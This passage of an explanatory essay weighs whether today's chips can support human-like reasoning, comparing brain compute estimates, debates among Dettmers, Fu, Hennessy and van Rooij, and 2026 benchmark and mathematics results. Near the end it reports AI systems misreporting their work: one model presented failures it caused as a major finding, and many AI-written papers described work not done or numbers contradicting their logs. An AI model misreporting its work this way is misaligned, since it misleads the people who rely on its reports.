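Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI, has suggested that a home computer from 1995, or even Intel's 286 chip from 1982, might be enough for a superbly written program. A 1995 machine did about 10⁸ operations per second, a million times fewer than Byrnes's figure. Byrnes knows of no written argument for the claim. The 286 is especially doubtful, since it can address only 16 megabytes of memory and would struggle to do even a few operations on each pixel of live video.

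There is therefore a fairly strong case that one modern chip can do enough arithmetic, but the claim that one gaming card has enough memory depends on a guess about how compactly software can store a person's knowledge.

### A lifetime of learning

The estimates so far cover running a human-level system, not training one. The brain learns and works at the same time, so its whole lifetime counts as training. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, which gives

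10¹⁵ operations per second × 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ operations

At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years. Meta used about 40 times as many for Llama 3.1 405B, and Brown and Fogelson's round figure for a Claude Opus model is 100 times as many, or 10²⁶. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the brain's total would also be 10²⁶. Leading laboratories have therefore probably used at least as much computation on a single model as a person's brain does in 30 years.

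Language models have learned from far more text than people do. By one critic's estimate, the language areas of the brain do about 10²² operations in 30 years. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations and used nearly a thousand times as much language as a person learns from. The brain has many synapses but limited time to learn. Because developers have plenty of text and chips are expensive, a model with fewer parameters and more training data suits them better.

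The comparison leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to produce the structure and learning rules that a newborn's brain already has. Ajeya Cotra, who used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 forecast of AI progress, estimated that all animals' nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations over that time. Repeating that computation would cost more than any developer could afford.

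Evolution can't have passed on much knowledge directly, though. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte for the entire body. It mostly provides a good way of learning. The 10²⁴ figure leaves out the evolution of that learning method, just as the price of nanochat's final training run leaves out the research that made the run cheap. If engineers had a learning method as good as the brain's, 10²⁴ operations would be enough. Without one they may need more, but unlike evolution, they can design methods deliberately and copy what works.

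### Twenty watts

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10¹³ per joule. Rubin does about 1.7 × 10¹² per joule at 16 bits, which makes the brain about 29 times as efficient, and 1.5 × 10¹³ at 4 bits, which makes the brain about 3 times as efficient. With Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, Rubin at 4 bits is about three times as efficient as the brain. This comparison, like the others in this section, therefore depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power.

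The difference in energy use is much larger for learning. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. The GPUs in Llama 3.1 405B's final training run, at their rated 700 watts each, would have used about 22 million kilowatt-hours, or 4,000 times as much. Part of the brain's advantage comes from storing memories in the same synapses that do the computing. This avoids moving data between memory and processor, which uses much of a chip's energy.

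Energy efficiency determines what a system costs to run but has little bearing on whether it can do the task. Byrnes points out that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2 an hour, well below the minimum wage where he lives. Power becomes a serious constraint when many systems run at once, since a million of these machines would need 20 gigawatts.

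## Arguments that today's hardware cannot reach human-like reasoning

A few modern chips can match most estimates of the brain's computing power, yet some researchers expect machines to fall short of human-like reasoning. The implications depend on which task they think requires too much computing power. If it is training, nobody can produce the system. If it is running a trained system, the system exists but works too slowly. If it is only running many copies, the system works but few people can use it.

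### Dettmers: computation is physical

Tim Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, starts from the cost of moving data. Dettmers works at the Allen Institute for AI and developed widely used methods for storing models in fewer bits. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever a person can. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Useful computation means bringing distant data together as well as doing arithmetic on it. As transistors shrink, arithmetic gets cheaper much faster than data movement does.
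2. Each equal step of progress takes a multiple of the resources that the last step took.
3. Better GPUs used to cover this rising cost, but their performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, circuits for copying blocks of data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.
4. These features have run out. Improvements to whole racks of chips will run out in 2026 or 2027, and the Transformer is already close to the physical optimum.
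5. Scaling therefore has one or two years left, counting from December 2025, and AGI will not happen.

Dettmers also counts physical work as part of AGI. He expects robots to have limited impact because data about the physical world costs too much to collect. Neither point rules out human-like reasoning, which doesn't require a robot.

The claim about 2018 is wrong as stated. Epoch AI found that price-performance grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, though its measure gives partial credit for narrower number formats, a gain Dettmers would call a one-off. Comparing chips at the same number format is a fairer test. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion operations per second, and the GB300, from 2025, reaches about 2,500 trillion, 20 times as many. Epoch AI puts the GB300's price at 5.5 times that of the P100, the V100's predecessor. If the V100 cost at least as much as the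 P100, 16-bit speed per dollar rose at least 3.6-fold in eight years. That is about 17% a year, which is real progress but far below 49%.

Half of the features Dettmers lists also came before the supposed peak. The P100 already had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and the V100 added tensor cores a year later. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that speed per chip doubled every 1.44 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.69 years for 32-bit. Memory size and bandwidth grew more slowly, and the gains generally came with higher prices and energy use, which fits his view better.

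The evidence from Rubin, which reached customers after he wrote, partly supports both sides. At the hourly costs Ibarra and colleagues estimate, a dollar buys about 18% fewer 16-bit operations on Rubin than on the GB200. But in their test of fast text generation, which depends mostly on moving data, Rubin cost about a third as much per token as the GB200.

Dettmers says developers used to get steady progress for roughly steady spending because GPUs improved exponentially, but the cost of the largest training runs has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Better price-performance accounts for only about a quarter of the recent growth in training compute. If chips stopped improving but budgets kept rising at their present rate, training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year instead of about fivefold.

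Dettmers is right that each step takes more compute than the last. According to the line that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the modern Transformer, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. But this doesn't show how many steps separate current models from human-like reasoning, and Dettmers doesn't estimate the number.

Better software can also replace some of the steps, as one of Dettmers's own examples shows. In a January 2026 post, he describes working with an open 8-billion-parameter model that solved essentially none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real programs. The model was bad at copying function names exactly, so its searches of the code failed. Matching each wrong name to the nearest real one raised the score to 7%. Making sure every command had its closing tag raised it to 14%, and further repairs brought it to 24%,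 one point below GPT-4o at the time. The model had the same number of parameters throughout.

### Fu: existing chips are mostly idle

Dan Fu, who worked on FlashAttention and leads the team that writes GPU code at the cloud company Together AI, replied the same month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's often use only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and that inference often uses less than 10%. Fu adds that the models of late 2025 were built on old hardware and did not yet reflect the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

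DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient baseline for estimating this headroom because its developers, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), report training it on 2,048 H800 chips. The table compares that run with one of the same length on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. The comparison assumes that better code raises utilization to 60%, the top of the usual range for language models. It uses the gain from 4-bit training that Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* gives for Llama 3.1 405B.

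| Change | Factor | Share, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization of 60% instead of 20% | 3× | 17% |
| 4-bit training instead of 8-bit | 1.9× | 10% |
| Blackwell instead of H800, at 8 bits | 2.5× | 14% |
| 100,000 chips instead of 2,048 | 49× | 59% |
| Total | about 700× | 100% |

Most of the 700-fold gain comes from buying 49 times as many GPUs. This is a good argument that training runs can get larger, but it doesn't answer Dettmers's objection, which is about the resources each improvement requires. DeepSeek-V3 was also a modest run. Brown and Fogelson's round figure for the training compute of a Claude Opus model is 30 times that of DeepSeek-V3, so the leading laboratories have already used part of this headroom. The first two rows would still help them, by a combined factor of 5.7. That is about one year of growth at the recent rate, so it would delay Dettmers's limit but not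 remove it.

The 20% figure needs careful reading because utilization depends on which peak speed it is measured against. DeepSeek-V3's training reached a useful speed per chip of 17% of the H800's peak for 8-bit numbers, or 33% of its peak for 16-bit numbers, and it used both formats. When chip designers double the advertised peak by halving the width of the numbers, utilization falls unless the memory and the links between chips keep up.

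During inference, better software may not be able to put the idle units to work. On a TPU v7, for example, Llama 3 70B does so little arithmetic per byte read from its cache that even perfect software would reach only about 5% of peak speed in that step. Single-digit utilization can therefore mean either that the code is bad or that the chip is already moving data as fast as it can. Changing the model so that it needs to move less data would help in either case.

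When Fu and Dettmers debated in January 2026, Dettmers stressed memory movement and Fu stressed unused capacity, according to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). These points partly overlap, because a chip waiting for data has unused capacity. Fu and Dettmers agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Fu also said that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, the small programs that determine how much of a chip's speed a model can use. If so, some of the unused capacity may be easier to exploit than when only a few specialists could write kernels.

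Dettmers's argument concerns training better models at an acceptable cost. It gives no reason to think that a finished human-like system would be too slow on present chips, and he regards efficient large-scale inference as largely a solved engineering problem. His forecast can be tested in 2028. He was wrong about scaling if larger training runs still produce clearly better models then, or if 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth per dollar are still climbing. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* implies a very different outlook for racks of chips. It roughly estimates that a model would need more than 400 trillion parameters in 2028, or 4,000 trillion in 2031, to be too large for a few groups of tightly linked chips. Those are projections, and the 2031 figure depends on hardware that nobody has built.

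### Hennessy: the easy gains have gone

Hennessy is much less pessimistic. The slides for his January 2026 lecture suggest five to ten years for AGI, with a question mark, so he is describing obstacles and not an impossibility. His case has these parts:

1. Specialized chips took over from general-purpose processors after about 2012. Their first decade is nearly over, and designers have harvested most of the easy gains.
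2. SRAM shrinks more slowly than the logic circuits around it, and DRAM lags too.
3. Demand for computation grows about fourfold a year, roughly twice the growth rate of GPUs. Developers have to make up the difference with more chips and longer training, which means more power and money.
4. Simply scaling existing models is unlikely to achieve AGI. It will take new algorithms, models and chip architectures, along with better manufacturing technology.

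The hardware premises are fairly uncontroversial, though people disagree about how much room for improvement is left. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models the limits on shrinking transistors and puts the ceiling for a conventional GPU between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. Rubin, at 1.3 × 10¹⁴, is already in that range. But the paper also cites a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, who included gains from specialization and economic efficiency. She expected computation per dollar to grow about a millionfold from its 2020 level before levelling off, which would take 35 years at 49% growth a year.

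Hennessy's remedy is to design everything together, from the model down to the silicon. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic about this approach. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that twofold gains in the model, the kernels and the chip can compound to 100-fold. His example is DeepSeek, which shaped its model's experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips. A 100-fold gain takes nearly seven doublings. In the controlled training experiments, improvements that looked independent often saved much less when combined than multiplying their individual savings would predict, so 100-fold seems optimistic.

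Conclusions about AGI drawn from hardware are harder to defend. Hennessy points out that a top chess player learns from perhaps 10,000 games, while a computer plays millions, and that a data centre draws 1,000 to 10,000 times as much power as a brain. These facts suggest that a better learning method exists, but they don't show that present methods will fall short of AGI, since a computer can play its millions of games in hours or days.

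OpenAI's experience gives some support to his doubts about scaling alone. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls that OpenAI considered AGI achievable "on current hardware" in 2024, when that meant Hopper GPUs. In February 2025 the company released a massive new model that had been very difficult to train, then announced its retirement in April and shut it down in July. Either high running costs or disappointing ability could explain the retirement. Unlike the much larger model, reasoning training raised scores at little extra training cost, and it didn't need a new kind of chip.

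Hennessy used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, to measure how far AI still had to go. The best score at the time was below 40%, which he graded F. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. That weakens his evidence that AI is still far from expert reasoning, although the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from the kind of new methods he was asking for.

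His concerns are the costs of training and of serving many users, and he warned that inference could use more power and money than training by 2026. One of his own slides suggests that smaller models could reduce these costs, showing a 14-billion-parameter model that reached 98% of the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter one with a fifth of the energy. The clearest evidence against his main judgement would be an ordinary Transformer that reached broad, expert-level reasoning through larger training runs alone. If new algorithms reached that level on present chips instead, he would be right about scaling, but hardware would not have been the obstacle.

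### Van Rooij and colleagues: learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that a learning problem they call AI-by-Learning is too hard for any computer. If they are right, the prices and speeds of chips would hardly matter.

A developer can sample pairs consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that chooses a suitable behaviour more often than random guessing would. If 5 of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, guessing succeeds 0.5% of the time, and the program has to beat that only by a small margin. The margin may shrink as the descriptions of situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of the length. The standard is far below human-like reasoning, which is what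 makes the claimed result so striking. The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that an efficient learning method could solve AI-by-Learning.
2. It could then also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a supply of strings, each with a yes-or-no label. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which. The learner would look for a program, and a test on fresh samples would show whether the program beats chance.
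3. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, by a 2022 result of the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara.
4. So no efficient learning method for AI-by-Learning exists.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. Computer scientists know no efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. In an abstract published by the Society for Mathematical Psychology, Van Rooij concludes that AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys" of human thinking.

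The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The learner must succeed on any distribution of situations and behaviours, however strange, and it has no prior knowledge of what kind of program to look for. Neerlandistiek (2024), a site on Dutch language and literature, includes the second assumption in its summary of the theorem, which holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, argues that the result depends entirely on the first allowance, that the samples may come from any distribution. The informal problem is about human behaviour, but the proof gives the learner samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can be nothing like human behaviour. If a method works on human behaviour but fails on those samples, step 2 of the proof fails. If the learner must cope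 with every distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that some functions are impossible to learn efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Real behaviour is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable distributions. Structure can make even an NP-hard problem manageable, as modern SAT solvers show. Guerzhoy also notes that replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that no efficient method can learn to classify ImageNet photographs, but AlexNet learned to do so in 2012.

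He considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms, so perhaps some part of human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary program. But people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for a long calculation. Learning becomes easier if the training data include these written steps. Without them, the problem may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. Many algorithms that people follow also exist as published code, which a model can learn from directly.

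A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, the type used in AlexNet, learn natural images easily because their design suits such images. The right bias for human reasoning may be unknown, or even impossible to find, but nobody has ruled out its existence, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it exists.

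The theorem concerns only training. In one of the two cases in Perfect-vs-Chance, a short, efficient program exists, so the proof allows for a human-like program that runs easily on today's chips but is hard to find. The theorem also has little to do with today's hardware in particular. If the search time doubled with each added unit of problem size, a computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only about 10 more units in the same time.

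Experiments can show that a valid theorem about ever-larger problems doesn't describe the problem developers face, though they can't refute the theorem itself. Learned systems that handle longer and more varied situations without an explosive rise in training compute would be evidence of this. The intractability claim would become much stronger if someone defined human-like behaviour precisely and proved that learning it, with its actual structure, is hard.

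## What current AI systems do on current hardware

A machine is powerful enough for a task if even one program can do the task on it. A program's failure is therefore little evidence that the machine is too weak, since proving that would require ruling out every possible program, including those nobody has written yet.

A program can combine the abilities of different models by choosing between them. If one model learns an unfamiliar game and another proves a theorem on the same chips, the program can do both, but it needs enough storage for both models.

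### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares and has to discover the controls, rules and goal by experiment. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

The scoring is strict. According to *Schema* (2026), which used the games to test another system, later levels carry more weight (level 5 counts five times as much as level 1), and each completed level earns

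credit = weight × (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a small cap on the bonus for beating the human figure. A game with seven levels has a total weight of 28. An AI that completes only the first level, with five times as many actions as a person, earns 0.04 ÷ 28, or 0.14%. A score below 1% can therefore hide a little real progress, and halving the number of actions quadruples the credit.

Scores rose quickly during 2026:

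| Model and release | Setup | Score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Standard | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Adapted by OpenAI | 38.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Standard | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Adapted | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Standard | 70.3% | $24,200 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Adapted | 100% | $4,100 |

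The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the November figures. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long histories.

This difference in record-keeping greatly affected scores. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score had earlier risen from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings. The same model scored about five times as high without any new chips, so weak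 hardware did not explain the 7.8%.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so brute-force trial and error doesn't explain the high scores. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Memorised solutions are also unlikely because ARC Prize doesn't publish the 55 games it uses for scoring, though developers can practise on 25 similar public ones. ARC Prize doesn't call the result AGI, since the games are short and predictable and have fixed goals.

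### Expert questions

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark Hennessy uses, show a similar rise over a longer period. The best score was 8% in early 2025. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% in September 2026, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

The first score and the last two are not quite comparable, because the early models answered from memory and the later ones could use tools. Some of the gain may come from looking things up or running calculations. This difference matters for measuring what the model knows, but much less for judging the hardware, because the tools run on ordinary computers.

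### How much new chips could explain

If price-performance grew 49% a year and the largest training runs fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the resources behind these models grew roughly as follows:

| Test | Period | Operations per dollar | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 8 months | 1.3× | 2.9× |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22 months | 2.1× | 19× |

A 1.3-fold gain is tiny compared with the change in the ARC-AGI-3 scores. It would lower the avoidable part of the loss by about 2%, according to the line that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for the modern Transformer, and the whole 2.9-fold growth in training compute would lower it by about 9%. The effect on test scores could still be larger, because they can jump when the loss changes only slightly. But the newest chips arrived too late to have contributed much to the change in scores. Nvidia made its first production shipments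 of Rubin in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and OpenAI released GPT-6 on 2 September.

Bigger training runs more plausibly explain part of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. But most of the extra compute came from bigger budgets rather than better chips, and reasoning training also spread during that period.

At maximum effort in the adapted setup, the cost of the ARC-AGI-3 test fell from $17,332 with GPT-6 Astra to $4,100 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a factor of 4.2 in eleven weeks. OpenAI cut its price per token by only 20% between the two models, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That price cut explains a factor of 1.25, whether it came from better chips, better software or a thinner profit margin. The remaining factor of 3.4 must come from using fewer tokens or a larger share of cached tokens, which are billed at a discount.

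ARC Prize (2025) reported that the best commercial model at the end of 2025 scored 37.6% on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $2.20 a puzzle. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% at $0.50 a puzzle.

### Open problems in mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that nobody had been able to answer, in addition to the results on matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform described earlier. In November, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. An OpenAI model proved half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for a theory of particle physics. The other half, known as the mass gap, is still open. The written proof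 is 1,147 pages long, according to Linford (2026) in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

The invariant subspace problem, which Claude settled in December, concerns lists of infinitely many complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. These lists, or vectors, form a space called ℓ². A bounded linear operator is a rule that turns each vector into another, respects addition and scaling, and never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor. An invariant subspace is a part of the space, like a line or plane through the origin, that the operator never moves any vector out of.

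A nontrivial invariant subspace is a part of a space that an operator maps into itself, other than the zero vector alone or the whole space. In finitely many dimensions (two or more), one always exists, because every matrix of complex numbers maps at least one line into itself. For decades mathematicians asked whether every operator on the infinite-dimensional space ℓ² also has one that is closed, meaning that it contains all its limit points. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator without one. When this operator is applied repeatedly to any nonzero vector, combinations of the results come as close as you like to every vector in ℓ².

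Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction:

1. Start with a space of finitely many dimensions and a nilpotent operator, meaning one that turns every vector into zero if applied enough times.
2. Join this space to larger ones of the same kind, in an increasingly complicated arrangement.
3. Change the operator slightly at each stage, by amounts small enough that the sequence of operators settles down to a limit.
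4. The limit is an operator on the whole of ℓ².

The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). On 6 December, *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) described an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three separate proof checkers. The rebuild also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces, the family that includes ℓ². This matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples in the broader family of Banach spaces.

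Fast searching, rather than anything like reasoning, could explain some of these results, but it is a much weaker explanation for the invariant subspace result. Trying subspaces one at a time would never finish, so the model needed an argument that covers all of them at once. Search is a more plausible explanation for the counterexample Claude found in July to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says the counterexample is just what he would expect from AI, because machines can check huge numbers of polynomials more easily than people can.

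An internal Anthropic model found that argument, and the company's researchers then confirmed it and improved its presentation. Anthropic's existing machines were therefore enough to solve this problem. The proof does not show whether the search took a few chips or thousands.

### How much arithmetic a running model does

For an open model, anyone can work out the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing 50 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as people usually talk, takes

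2 × 37 × 10⁹ × 50 = 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s

That is less than half a percent of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and below the bottom of his range for the mechanistic method, 10¹³ FLOP/s. It is also about 0.4% of an H100's peak speed.

This comparison is loose, and mostly understates the hardware the model needs. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each would need the memory of four TPU v7 chips. It uses 37 billion of them for each token. At 50 tokens a second, reading those parameters takes a quarter of one chip's memory bandwidth, while the arithmetic takes only 0.16% of the chip's peak speed. With batching, many users share a much larger machine, and 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s is one user's share.

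Hard problems also take many tokens. Writing a million tokens of reasoning at this speed would take five and a half hours and 7.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, not counting attention. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would do that many in 74 seconds. Running 270 copies of the model in parallel on one problem would match that rate. DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, can't do the full range of human reasoning tasks, so its low figure doesn't measure how much computing those tasks need.

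The leading laboratories keep their parameter counts secret, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for Astra or Fable, but they can see what some tasks cost. For ARC-AGI-3, the rows below give the cost of the whole test divided by its 55 games.

| Task | Who or what did it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One ARC-AGI-2 puzzle | GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.50 |
| One ARC-AGI-3 game | GPT-6.2 Sol, adapted setup, 98.2% | $27 |
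| One ARC-AGI-3 game | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup, 100% | $75 |
| One ARC-AGI-3 game | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup, 70.3% | $440 |
| One ARC-AGI-3 game | A paid human participant | $13, plus $5 for finishing |

At Ibarra and colleagues' estimate of $3.57 an hour, $75 would pay for 21 hours on a Rubin GPU, which could do 3 × 10²⁰ operations in that time at its 16-bit peak. A participant's brain, at 10¹⁵ operations per second, would do 6 × 10¹⁷ in the ten minutes or so that a game took, which is 500 times fewer. Astra probably did far fewer than 3 × 10²⁰ operations, since the price includes OpenAI's profit and generating text rarely gets near peak speed. But Astra may well have done more arithmetic per game than a person's brain does, even though DeepSeek-V3 does less per second.

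### Work that fell short

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results as it would an employee's. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a newer group of six. None met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

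A model that meets 65% of the requirements may have automated less than 65% of the job, because the requirements it misses may be the hard ones. In the November research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models.

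Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, with internet access, powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who posed the problems, and 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, Inc. Russia reports. Many papers described work that the system had not done, or gave numbers that contradicted its own logs. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it also judged the papers. Scientists who reviewed its verdicts on scientific quality agreed with about two-thirds of them.

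AI systems can complete a small but growing share of paid freelance projects. On the Remote Labor Index, a project counts as complete only if the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system completed 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work because they favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark. The Epoch results support his view of current ability, but they don't support a claim that the chips are inadequate. That claim would need evidence about what caused the failures.

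### Whether hardware, training or method is at fault

The token-budget mistake had little to do with computing power. Raising the budget would have required changing one number, and GPT-6 Astra missed signs of the problem in results it already had.

Reliance on first attempts is more plausibly a hardware problem, because each further attempt costs money, and cheaper chips would help if drafts improved steadily with more attempts. The Carnegie Mellon results suggest that more time alone isn't enough. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours on each problem and GLM-5.3 spent 13.9, and both did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra's median was 1.3 hours. Because these are different models, the figures don't show how much Astra would have gained from another 18 hours.

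Training is the more likely reason for the reused ideas and missed findings. Reasoning training helped most in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but no program can reliably judge whether a research idea is original or which of ten results matters most. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that AI systems did better work on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also seems to reflect training. The two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index and have the same price per token, but Fable scores 17 points higher on tasks from Epoch's own work. But on another test of professional tasks, OpenAI puts Astra's cost per task at about a twentieth of Fable's, with Fable at its maximum setting. Fable may therefore do better partly because it uses more computation.

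The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. In a test by Robocurve, GPT-6 Astra's successor had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. New control software, which let it send several commands without waiting for another response, raised its success rate from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10. The average computing cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72 (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*).

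Hardware could still be part of the problem. An Epoch employee learns from months of corrections, while a finished model's parameters are fixed, so it can learn only from the text in front of it. A system that kept learning on the job might need much more computing power than present models use, as Dalrymple's estimate for the brain implies. Epoch's test compared finished models, so it can't rule this out. Running the same model with ten times the computing per task would help separate the causes. If the failures persisted, but better training at the same size and speed then eliminated them, hardware would not have been the obstacle.

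Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1, unlike earlier systems, usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
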